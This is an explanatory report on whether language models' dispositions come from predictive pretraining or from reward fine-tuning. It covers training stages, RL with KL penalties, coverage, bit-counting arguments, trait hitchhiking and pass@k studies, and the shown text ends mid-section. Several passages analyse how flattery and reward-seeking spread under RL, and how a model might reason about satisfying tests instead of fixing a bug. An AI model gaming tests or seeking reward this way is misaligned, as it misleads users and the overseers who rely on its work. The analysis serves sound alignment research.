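# Do language models get their dispositions from predictive pretraining or from reward fine-tuning?

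## The training stages and the question of where dispositions come from

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers build a chatbot in two broad steps. In pretraining, they train the network to predict a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it on far less material so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Some of the fine-tuning is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and each update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

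Some trained language models flatter their users, some hedge everything, and some cut corners on programming jobs more readily than others. Researchers disagree about which part of training produces such tendencies. One view is that pretraining supplies a stock of characters and habits, drawn from the people and fictional figures in its text, and fine-tuning mainly selects among them (the "persona selection model" is a developed version of this view). Another is that reward training instils the tendencies that matter, because that is the stage where developers decide which behaviour to reward. Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the RL stage teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless, among other things.

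Neuroscientists have had a related argument about dopamine, a chemical that many of them treated for decades as the brain's signal for learning from reward. Experiments indicate that dopamine can also help animals learn which events follow which when no reward is present. Learning from reward and learning to predict may therefore be less separate than the two sides of the dispute about language models assume.

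### From raw text to assistant

In pretraining, the quantity that training pushes down is the next-token loss:

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $D$ for the collection of text, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ for the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Each token in the text adds to the loss, and the lower the probability the model gave it, the more it adds. A token given a probability of one half adds 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred adds 4.6.

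Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than responding to it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3 might follow the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", because such lines often appear in exam papers.

Many developers now add midtraining before fine-tuning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised material, such as code, mathematics and instructions, with general text. It is shorter than pretraining and usually longer than fine-tuning, and it still uses the next-token loss. Midtraining has no sharp boundaries or agreed definition. *OctoThinker* (2025) offers its own definition and traces the word to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024.

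The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data along with its models, so its Olmo 3 family shows how much training each stage involves. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion of midtraining, then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. These stages took about 47 days for the larger model, and fine-tuning its reasoning version took about nine. The team deliberately included instruction data and "thinking traces" (reasoning written out before an answer) in the midtraining mix. The released base model has therefore already been trained on examples of how an assistant behaves, and a trait it shows need not have come from ordinary web text.

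Everything after the base model is post-training, and it usually opens with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example conversations or worked solutions that show the behaviour they want, and train the model to predict them. The loss is the same one again, with $x$ now the user's prompt and $y$ the model reply to imitate:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

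*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) documents a rerun of the training stages of OLMo 2, an earlier model from the same institute. In that rerun, midtraining and SFT use almost the same loss function, but midtraining applies it to every token, while SFT applies it only to the tokens of the assistant's replies.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) often comes next. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, using the model as it was before DPO as the reference. The model generates no new answers during this training.

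In reinforcement learning it does. The model samples its own answers, something scores them, and training pushes up the expected score:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

$R(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second term is a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, normally the model at the start of the run. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. *Lecture 5*, from a course by the post-training researcher Nathan Lambert, notes that developers usually remove the penalty in RL on single-turn mathematics by setting $\beta$ to zero.

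The two main kinds of reward fine-tuning differ in where the reward $R$ comes from. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices and computes the reward. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the second network with an automatic check. If the task is to sum the primes below 20, an answer of 77 gets a reward of 1. If the task is to write a function, the reward depends on whether the code passes its tests.

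Fine-tuning uses much less data than pretraining. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for RLHF, used about 10,000 demonstrations, then 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning (RL), according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Later recipes are larger, and their stages follow a less regular order. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its 2025 reasoning model R1 by running large-scale RL, using the resulting model to help sample about 800,000 training examples, doing supervised fine-tuning on those, and then running RL again.

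### Two divisions that people run together

Discussions of this subject slide between "pretraining versus post-training" and "prediction versus reward", as if these drew the same line.

| Stage | What the model trains on | Training signal | Before or after the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | trillions of tokens of general text | prediction | before |
| Midtraining | selected documents mixed with general text | prediction | before |
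| SFT | example replies | prediction | after |
| DPO | pairs of better and worse answers | preference | after |
| RLHF | the model's own answers, scored by a learned model | reward | after |
| RLVR | the model's own answers, checked automatically | reward | after |

SFT is part of post-training, but it still trains the model by prediction. As CSET puts it, the model is still learning the most likely next word, only from a narrower and better-chosen text. DPO is not clearly prediction or reward training, since it learns from judgements about answers but never grades new ones. Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot therefore tests all of post-training at once. If the chatbot is more polite, the comparison can't show whether reward made it so. Isolating the effect of reward requires comparing the model just before RL with the model just after.

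Even classifying stages by their loss function can mislead, because the loss function doesn't determine where the training text comes from. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, object on this ground to the common view that SFT is imitation and RL is discovery. Demonstrations can come from human writers, from a stronger model, or from a search that kept only the solutions that worked. For example, the model learned DeepSeek's 800,000 examples by prediction, but an earlier round of reward training had shaped their content.

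The two kinds of objective differ in whose text they average over. The prediction formulas average over $D$, documents or replies that already exist, while the reward formula averages over the model's own output, drawn from $p_\theta$. A behaviour that the model never produces is therefore never rewarded, however large the reward would have been, whereas a single demonstration can train the model on it directly.

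At a 2016 conference, Yann LeCun, Facebook's head of AI research, compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning is the bulk, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry on top. In his slides, which he reused in *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), he based the comparison on how much information each method provides. Pure RL provides a few bits for some samples, supervised learning 10 to 10,000 bits per sample, and predicting future video frames millions, though he called those bits unreliable. By 2019, according to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019), LeCun had changed "unsupervised" to "self-supervised", meaning that the labels come from the data itself, as when a model learns to predict the next word of a text. Researchers at DeepMind responded with a picture of a cake covered in cherries.

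For language models the numbers are smaller, but prediction can still provide much more information than reward. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a pass-or-fail check gives at most one bit for a whole answer. In computing power, however, post-training has overtaken pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows estimates by the analysts SemiAnalysis for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Pretraining fell from 67% of their computing in early 2024 to 7% at the end of 2026, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. Much of that 55% is used to generate answers rather than to learn from them (for Olmo 3, generation took 5 to 14 times the computing of the training updates). Neither ratio is enough to tell where a model's character comes from, because one bit can choose between two characters if the model can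 already play both.

### Dispositions and abilities

In this report, a disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a particular way across many situations, while an ability is something the model can do. Much of the research literature uses the terms "propensity" and "capability" instead. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes the difference as what a system tends to do versus what it can do.

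A model can have the ability to write insecure code without having the disposition to. If a teacher asks for a web form with a security hole to show a class, and the model writes one, that single success proves the ability. The model has the disposition if it puts security holes in a good share of the ordinary programs people request without mentioning security. A disposition is a rate, so no single answer can prove it. Nearly every competent coding model has the ability, but hopefully few have the disposition.

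Measurements also distinguish dispositions from abilities. More of an ability never hurts on a task that requires it, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that either too much or too little of many tendencies can spoil the result. Caution is one example. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure choose dangerous tools, found that this tendency was largely independent of general capability.

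Fine-tuning can change a model's disposition to use an ability without changing the ability itself. CSET infers this from jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to produce what its makers trained it to refuse, and from experiments in which further fine-tuning undid the refusals. The harmful ability had stayed in the network, mostly unexpressed. So evidence that RL adds no new abilities would not show whether RL sets the dispositions.

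### What "comes from" can mean

The claim that most dispositions come from pretraining can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

In the simplest sense, which is causal, a trait comes from a training stage if changing that stage changes the trait. Researchers can test this by removing certain documents from the pretraining data or changing what is rewarded in fine-tuning, then training again and measuring the trait. Such experiments can settle the question for a given trait and a given change. They are less able to show which stage contributes most, because changing either one may alter the trait, and nobody has a common unit for comparing the replacement of a tenth of the documents with the replacement of a tenth of the reward.

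The claim may instead be that a given stage explains differences between models, such as why one company's chatbot flatters more than another's. The answer then depends on which models are compared. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o. If so, pretraining explains none of the differences among them, because it did not vary. Lorica (2026) makes a similar comparison of ability in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reporting that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, with much of the gain coming from RL. Pretraining could still have contributed to what all these models are like, just as genes contribute to the traits of clones even though heritability in a population of clones is zero.

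The claim can also be about how much each stage changed a behaviour's frequency. Suppose that a behaviour appears in one output in a million early in pretraining, in one in a hundred from the base model, and in ninety in a hundred after RL. Pretraining multiplied its frequency by 10,000 and RL by 90, so by ratio pretraining contributed most of the change. In percentage points, pretraining added just under 1 and RL added 89, so RL contributed nearly all of it. Both calculations are correct, and people tend to use points when they care about what users will encounter and ratios when they care about where a behaviour was first formed.

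Asking what share of a disposition comes from each training stage has a deeper problem, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a developer studying flattery trains all four combinations of two base models and two reward schemes. The cells show how many answers in a hundred flatter the user after fine-tuning.

| | Reward ignores flattery | Reward favours flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Base model never flatters | 0 | 0 |
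| Base model flatters in 1 answer in 100 | 1 | 90 |

The top right cell is 0 because RL reinforces only answers the model itself produces, and in this case none of them are flattering. In the bottom right cell, one in every hundred samples is flattering, and a long run reinforces these until flattering answers become the norm.

Replacing the base model with the one that never flatters removes all 90 points, which would make pretraining responsible for 100% of the effect. Removing the reward for flattery removes 89 of the 90 points, which would make reward responsible for 99%. These shares add up to 199%. An analysis of variance over the four cells instead attributes 34% of the variance to the base model, 33% to the reward and 33% to the combination of the two. Those percentages hold only when the four cells are equally represented. Reward explains all the variation among models that start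 from the flattering base, while the base model explains all the variation among models that get the flattering reward.

The same argument applies if the base model flatters very rarely rather than never. Suppose that reward multiplies the odds of flattery by a fixed amount. Raising the rate from 1 in 100 answers to 90 in 100 takes a factor of 891. The same factor would raise a rate of one in a million to about 9 in 10,000, which hardly anyone would notice.

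Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum but makes the percentages even less meaningful. In log odds, the final model stands at +2.2, with −4.6 from the base model and +6.8 from the reward, which would make pretraining responsible for −209% of the flattery and reward for 309%. When two causes multiply, there is no fact about how much of the outcome each one produced. An experiment can instead hold the reward fixed and swap the base model, or hold the base model fixed and swap the reward. A study that varies only one of them can show that it matters but can't show that the other doesn't.

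## What theory says reward training can change

The flattery example assumed that reward multiplies the odds of a behaviour by a fixed factor. For RL with a KL penalty, that assumption follows from the objective. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution a model would have if training maximised the penalised reward perfectly:

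$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

An answer's new probability is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by $Z(x)$ so that the new probabilities add up to one.

The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a version of it. Call any candidate distribution $q$. The KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so the reward can move inside the same average:

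$$\mathbb{E}_q[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log \frac{q}{p_{\text{ref}}\,e^{R/\beta}}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

$Z$ does not depend on $q$, so the best $q$ minimizes the last divergence. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the best $q$ is $\pi^*$.

### A common behaviour and a rare one

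Suppose a behaviour earns one unit more reward than anything else the model might do, and $\beta$ is 0.2. The factor is then $e^5$, or about 148. If the behaviour started at 2%, its odds rise from 2:98 to about 3:1, and it ends at 75%. A behaviour that started at one in a billion ends at one in 6.7 million, so few users would ever see it. The table repeats the calculation for weaker penalties.

| $\beta$ | Factor on the odds | Behaviour that starts at 2% | Behaviour that starts at one in a billion |
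|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 75% | 1 in 6.7 million |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.8% | 1 in 45,000 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% | 33% |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Making a behaviour nearly certain incurs a penalty of about $\beta \log(1/p)$, where $p$ is its starting probability. At $\beta = 0.2$, the penalty is 0.8 units for the 2% behaviour, which is less than the one unit of reward it earns, and 4.1 units for the one-in-a-billion behaviour, which is more. At $\beta = 0.02$, the penalty for the rare behaviour falls to 0.4 units, so the reward outweighs it. The change between these two settings is abrupt, and Li and Liu use the same formula to explain why reward training can seem to transform a model suddenly.

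More importantly for dispositions, the formula implies that the starting model's habits carry over wherever the reward makes no distinction, because two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had before training. If an automatic check looks only at the final number in a maths solution, and the base model writes nine patient correct solutions for every curt one, then that ratio is still nine to one at the optimum.

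Korbak and colleagues interpret all this as Bayesian updating, with the original model as the prior, $e^{R/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the fine-tuned model as the posterior. This interpretation explains why the penalty is needed. Without the penalty, the best possible model would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring text, even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They cite earlier observations that reward training reduced fluency and variety in translation, summarisation and story generation. They even suggest that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models.

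That goes further than the algebra, which is the same under either description. The developer also chooses the coefficient $\beta$, and so decides how strong the "evidence" is. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account doesn't explain why reward in RLHF runs grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula does give that relation if the rewards of the original model's answers follow a bell curve, but only across the optima for different values of $\beta$, not over the course of a single run.

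A bigger worry is that real training may not end up near this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping the run once the model has moved a certain distance. When developers set $\beta$ to zero, as they usually do for RL on mathematics, the objective rates every distribution over passing answers equally, whether the answers are patient or curt. Which distribution the model ends up with depends on the path training takes, starting from what the model already produces.

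### Whether sampling finds the behaviour

At $\beta = 0.02$, the optimum gives nearly all the probability to a behaviour that started at one in a billion. Training may still never reach that optimum, because RL only grades answers that the model has written, and the chance that such a behaviour appears even once in ten million sampled answers is about 1%. A behaviour that starts at 2% appears often enough to be graded. If the model writes 16 answers to each prompt, at least one of them will show the behaviour for 28% of the prompts.

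The technical name for this requirement is coverage: the model must already give good answers enough probability for sampling to find them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study it mainly through best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and a scorer keeps the best. They define a coverage profile:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi) = \Pr_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

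Here $\hat\pi$ is the pretrained model and $\pi$ is some source of good answers. The profile is the share of answers drawn from $\pi$ that are at least N times as likely under $\pi$ as under $\hat\pi$, so a lower number means better coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that with roughly N samples, best-of-N falls short of $\pi$ in reward by about this share. For RL, they write only that researchers believe some form of coverage is necessary.

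Low next-token loss doesn't guarantee good coverage, because the loss is an average and coverage concerns the tail. Suppose model A gives every good answer a third of the probability it has under $\pi$, while model B matches $\pi$ exactly on 95% of good answers but makes the other 5% about 3.6 billion times less likely than $\pi$ does. Both have a KL divergence of 1.1 from $\pi$. In a thousand samples, model A can produce any of the good answers, but model B will almost never produce one from that last 5%. If those are the answers in which an assistant admits a mistake, rewarding model B for admitting mistakes will have little effect.

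Chen and colleagues saw a version of this in small models trained on a graph-reasoning task. The models' KL divergence from the data kept falling during training, but their coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did. Their main theorem is more encouraging. It shows that next-token prediction still tends to produce good coverage, faster than it lowers the average loss and without being slowed by long answers. The theorem requires the training text to contain good answers at a reasonable rate.

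Web text contains many con artists, pedants and kind experts, so a base model probably covers a wide range of characters. But the coverage profile is an average over the text. If a habit occurs in one document in a million and the model misses it completely, the profile worsens by only one part in a million. A model can therefore have excellent coverage overall and still lack a rare disposition, including one its developers would like to reward.

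Their theory is about correct answers, and *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* extends it to motivations. The paper uses "motivations" to mean the high-level features inside a network that shape which character it plays, and makes no claim about felt desires. Reward can act only on the motivations that come up while the model explores. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug, and reasons about what the user needs in 99 out of 100 attempts and about how to satisfy the tests in the other one. If all the fixes pass, the reward doesn't favor either kind of reasoning, and the 99 to 1 ratio should roughly persist. If only the test-focused attempts pass, 1% is common enough for RL to find that reasoning and amplify it.

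Reward training can sometimes teach a model a behaviour that it initially has a very low probability of producing. Li and Liu call the set of behaviours that a model can produce within a realistic budget its "accessible support". Some rare behaviours fall just outside this set because they require several unlikely steps in a row. If a behaviour takes nine steps and each has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all nine succeed is one in a billion. If RL on easier tasks raises each step to 80%, the model completes all nine 13% of the time, even though it may never have done so before. This approach doesn't work for a behaviour that is rare because of a single unlikely step.

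### The two gradients

Prediction depends much less than reward training on what the model already does, as its gradient shows. If a vocabulary had only three tokens, the model would compute a raw score for each and convert the scores into probabilities, say 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the third token comes next in the text, the next-token loss pushes the three scores by −0.7, −0.2 and +0.9. The error has one component per vocabulary item, so a real vocabulary may produce 100,000 components at every position, and the text determines which score should go up.

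In RL the model follows the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

The advantage $A(x,y)$ measures how much better answer $y$ scored than the model's usual answer to prompt $x$. The vector $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the one imitation would use if $y$ were a demonstration. Reward scales the whole vector by a single number, and in the simplest methods the same number applies to every token of the answer.

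Suppose the model samples its most likely token, which has probability 0.7. If the advantage is +1, the three tokens' scores change by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. If it is −1, they change by −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. A negative advantage therefore lowers the sampled token's score and raises the other two. It contains no information about which alternative is better, so the larger increase goes to the one that was already more likely.

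*RL in Name Only?* concludes from this kind of analysis that the standard way of applying RL to language models is effectively supervised learning driven by outcomes. It tests this on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, which compares several answers to the same prompt. On two sets of arithmetic and number problems, repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own graded answers, good and bad, did about as well as GRPO. The experiments used Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2 models, so they are weak evidence about today's much larger runs. But the mathematical point, that a successful answer in RL is a demonstration the model wrote for itself, doesn't depend on size.

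Whether the training text comes from demonstrations or from the model itself matters most for rare behaviour. If a whole answer is treated as a single choice, a demonstration pushes that answer's score up by one minus its current probability, so unlikely answers get the strongest push. In RL, the average push is proportional to how often the model produces the answer. For a behaviour with a probability of one in a billion, one demonstration gives a push of almost 1, while RL with an advantage of +1 gives an average push of a billionth. A little supervised fine-tuning can make the behaviour common enough for RL to reinforce it. An experimenter who compared only the models before and after RL would then credit reward with a disposition that it could not have started.

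### Counting bits

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, argued in 2026 that language models still get their abilities mostly from imitation, meaning pretraining and SFT, and much less from RLVR. His first reason is that RL conveys orders of magnitude less information per hour of computing than imitation does. He suggests that even if RLVR took half of a model's training compute, it might supply only 0.01% of the information the model gets from training.

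Difficult tasks widen the gap. A pass-or-fail check yields a full bit of information only if the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 2% it yields 0.14 bits on average, and at one in a billion it yields almost none.

Byrnes also gives an invented example measured in "bits of selection", where each bit doubles the chance of success. Imitation takes a model from a vanishingly small chance of succeeding at a task to 0.1%, which is 322 bits, and RL takes it from there to 90%, which is 10 bits. The 322 bits correspond to a starting chance of about one in 10¹⁰⁰, roughly what one might expect of a network that writes random tokens.

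This is the ratio measure from the discussion of what "comes from" can mean, and Byrnes grants that going from 0.1% to 90% is a big deal in practice. The 322 also depends on the length of the answer. Random tokens are far less likely to make up a long correct answer than a short one, so doubling the length would roughly double the bits for imitation, even if RL contributed as much as before. Most of those bits go toward producing coherent text. Every character a model might play needs coherent text, whether honest or dishonest, so the count has little bearing on which one it will play.

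Critics also objected that goals and dispositions may take very little information to specify and still matter enormously, whereas most of what pretraining supplies is facts, such as what a particular bakery is known for. The arithmetic supports this objection. Picking one character out of a million takes about 20 bits. InstructGPT's RL stage used 31,000 prompts, so even if each grade carried only a hundredth of a bit, the total would be 310 bits. That is many times more than needed to pick one character, provided the reward distinguishes between them.

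Byrnes agreed with much of this but denied that pretraining is irrelevant to goals. A base model may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat, which already looks rather like pursuing a goal. If the model has tools, the same expectations about how people behave can turn into real actions, which would still come from pretraining and follow a human pattern. He expects RL to wear away the niceness that earlier stages instil, but admitted that he can't derive from first principles how fast this would happen.

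Another objection is that if RL is so inefficient, companies should not spend a fifth or more of their training compute on it, since a sensible company shifts its spending until the last dollar on each method buys the same improvement. The objection is stronger now that, by SemiAnalysis' estimates, the leading companies use far more compute for post-training than for pretraining. In response, Byrnes narrowed the claim in his argument's heading from RL contributing far less to capabilities per hour to RL conveying less information. He replied that RLVR makes a small change to the model, but one that makes it much better at what companies care about. Imitating a stronger model could make the same change for less money, and companies do this when they can, but a company at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate and so uses RL.

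That reply seems right, but it is a concession on most of what matters for dispositions, because a small change in information can produce a large change in behaviour. The change to the network's weights needn't be small either. Byrnes expected RL's share of the weight changes to be about as tiny as its share of the information, unless learning rates differ drastically. But a one-bit grade on a thousand-token answer multiplies a gradient from all thousand tokens, so the amount of information doesn't limit how far the weights move.

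Byrnes also cites as evidence that the reasoning models write out before answering has remained mostly readable. Imitation of human text keeps it readable, while the reward usually depends only on the final answer and so would let the reasoning drift into gibberish. He infers that RL has not transformed the models. (He also cites studies in which base models solve the same problems as their RL-trained versions when given many attempts.) A critic answered that a network can acquire new internal habits and still write in ordinary English. Byrnes replied that RL may add some new habits without remaking the model.

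The exchange is mainly about abilities and RLVR. Byrnes sets RLHF aside because it isn't meant to create abilities, but RLHF is the stage where developers most directly reward manners and character. He also counts SFT on another company's RL-produced reasoning as RL, even though its loss function is next-token prediction. Classifying it by its loss function would change how much of the same training run counts as imitation.

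### Traits that spread along with reward

A count of bits can't predict which traits will become more common in a particular RL run. Several groups have approached that problem with mathematics like that of population genetics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. It is meant to identify which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can address the cause. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research report verifying the framework empirically across RL pipelines and models.

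A separate paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under selection:

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega_t, s) + \text{transmission}$$

$T_t$ is the average trait score of the model's answers at step $t$, and $s$ is the score of an individual answer, for example 1 if it flatters the user and 0 if it doesn't. The relative weight $\omega_t$ is an answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when answers with the trait have a higher average relative weight than answers without it. The transmission term covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero in the paper's toy model, where each answer's score stays fixed.

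Suppose 20 of a model's 100 answers are flattering and the other 80 are plain. Of the flattering answers, 12 are correct, compared with 40 of the plain ones. The reward depends only on correctness, and one update multiplies the weight of each correct answer by 1.5, then rescales all the weights to add up to one.

| | Share of answers | Correct | Average weight before rescaling | Share after the update |
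|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 20% | 60% | 1.30 | 20.6% |
| Plain | 80% | 50% | 1.25 | 79.4% |

The average weight over all answers is 1.26, so the relative weight of flattering answers is 1.30/1.26, or 1.032. The covariance is $0.2 \times 1.032 - 0.2$, or about 0.006, and flattery rises by that amount. It rises even though nobody rewarded it, because this model's flattering answers happened to be correct more often than its other answers.

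If training continues until every answer is correct, 23% of answers end up flattering, because 12 of the original 52 correct answers were flattering. From then on, all answers earn the same reward and the covariance is zero. A direct reward for flattery could have raised that share to nearly 100%. So in this simple setting, an unrewarded trait can rise only as far as its correlation with reward allows, and that correlation existed before RL began. The reward curve also doesn't show how the trait is changing. In the toy model of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the reward curve is the same across settings in which the trait changes differently.

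In real networks, answers share parameters, so an update that favours flattering solutions in mathematics may also make the model flatter people who ask for relationship advice. The Price equation would record that change in $\omega_t$ after it happened, but it couldn't have predicted it, because it isn't really a theory of how models generalise.

For a prediction one needs to know how quickly the weights change. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) takes the policy gradient under GRPO and derives an approximate rule for the log odds $L$ of a behaviour that appears in a fraction $\pi$ of sampled answers:

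$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

The product $\kappa\eta$ is a learning constant for the training recipe, and $g$ is the behaviour's reward advantage, measured in standard deviations of reward among answers to the same prompt. The Beam developers fitted the constant to a single run. They found that the behaviour's frequency after SFT and its reward advantage together predicted how that frequency changed during RL better than the frequency after SFT alone. The model after SFT was informative about safety-relevant behaviours, but RL could still change their frequency dramatically.

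The rule makes a rare behaviour spread very slowly. If a behaviour that starts at 1% of answers needs 100 batches to reach half, then with the same advantage one that starts at 0.1% needs about 940, and one that starts at one in a million needs more than 900,000. The KL-penalised optimum, by contrast, adds the same amount to a behaviour's log odds however rare it was at the start. Ordinary training therefore favours what is already common much more than its own objective requires. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes similar "rich-get-richer" dynamics and focuses on what pretraining, midtraining and early SFT put in place before the main RL run.

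A disposition that is very rare before RL may not stay rare. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied RL makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A model that works out what its grader will reward can use the same approach on a coding task and on a customer complaint, whereas a trick for one kind of coding task is useless everywhere else.

The Beam developers' analysis gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight in proportion to the fraction of answers that show it, multiplied by its average advantage. Suppose each environment has its own useful trick, which the model uses in 10% of its answers there, while reward-seeking appears in 0.1% of answers everywhere and works equally well. With 10 equally common environments, each trick appears in 1% of the batch and gains weight ten times as fast as reward-seeking. With 1,000 environments, each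 trick appears in only 0.01% of the batch, and reward-seeking gains weight ten times as fast as any of them. The rates are equal at 100 environments, or at 1,000 if reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* shows the same kind of trade-off. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the RL environments must be for it to dominate by the end. On logarithmic axes, the boundary between the cases where it dominates and those where it doesn't is close to a straight line. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking may have a further advantage, because a model that reasons explicitly about reward may find better strategies faster, even if it reasons badly at first. The same comment notes that variety helps reward-seeking only if what the model learns about seeking reward in one environment carries over to the others. Otherwise, the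 model has to build up the habit separately in each environment, from a low starting rate each time, and adding more environments gives reward-seeking no advantage.

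## Tests of whether reinforcement learning adds abilities the base model lacked

If RL only reinforces answers the model already samples, a base model with enough attempts should solve every problem its RL-trained version solves. Researchers have tested this mainly on mathematics, programming and puzzles, where a program can check each answer. Some prominent results from 2025 supported the prediction. Experiments with smaller, more controlled tasks have since found ways to use RL to train models to solve problems their base models can't solve even with many attempts.

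### The pass@k test

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@1000 indicates whether the model can find a solution at all. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw a larger number n of answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random batch of k would include at least one of them:

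$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 5 correct answers out of 1,024, pass@1 is 0.5% and pass@128 is 49%.

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt, while its RL-trained version always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The RL model scores 60% no matter how many attempts (k) it gets at each problem. The base model starts at 5%, overtakes the RL model at k = 18 and reaches 99.9% at k = 128. Here RL made the model far more reliable but able to solve fewer problems. If RL had mostly taught the model to solve problems that were out of reach before, the RL model would have kept its lead as k increased.

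### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on open models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 base models (7, 14 and 32 billion) with versions that other groups had trained by RLVR. The six benchmarks ranged from school word problems (GSM8K) to a hard American competition (AIME 2024). The RL models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

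The same pattern appeared in code generation and visual reasoning, but those RL runs started from models that already had some fine-tuning. These comparisons therefore isolate the effect of RL but don't show what the base model could do.

The base and RL-trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On the 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a programming benchmark, the base model solved 23 problems and the RL-trained version solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

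Yue and colleagues also did their own RL runs, which show how the two ends of the curve move during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from Omni-MATH. The table gives its percentages on held-out Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, a different benchmark.

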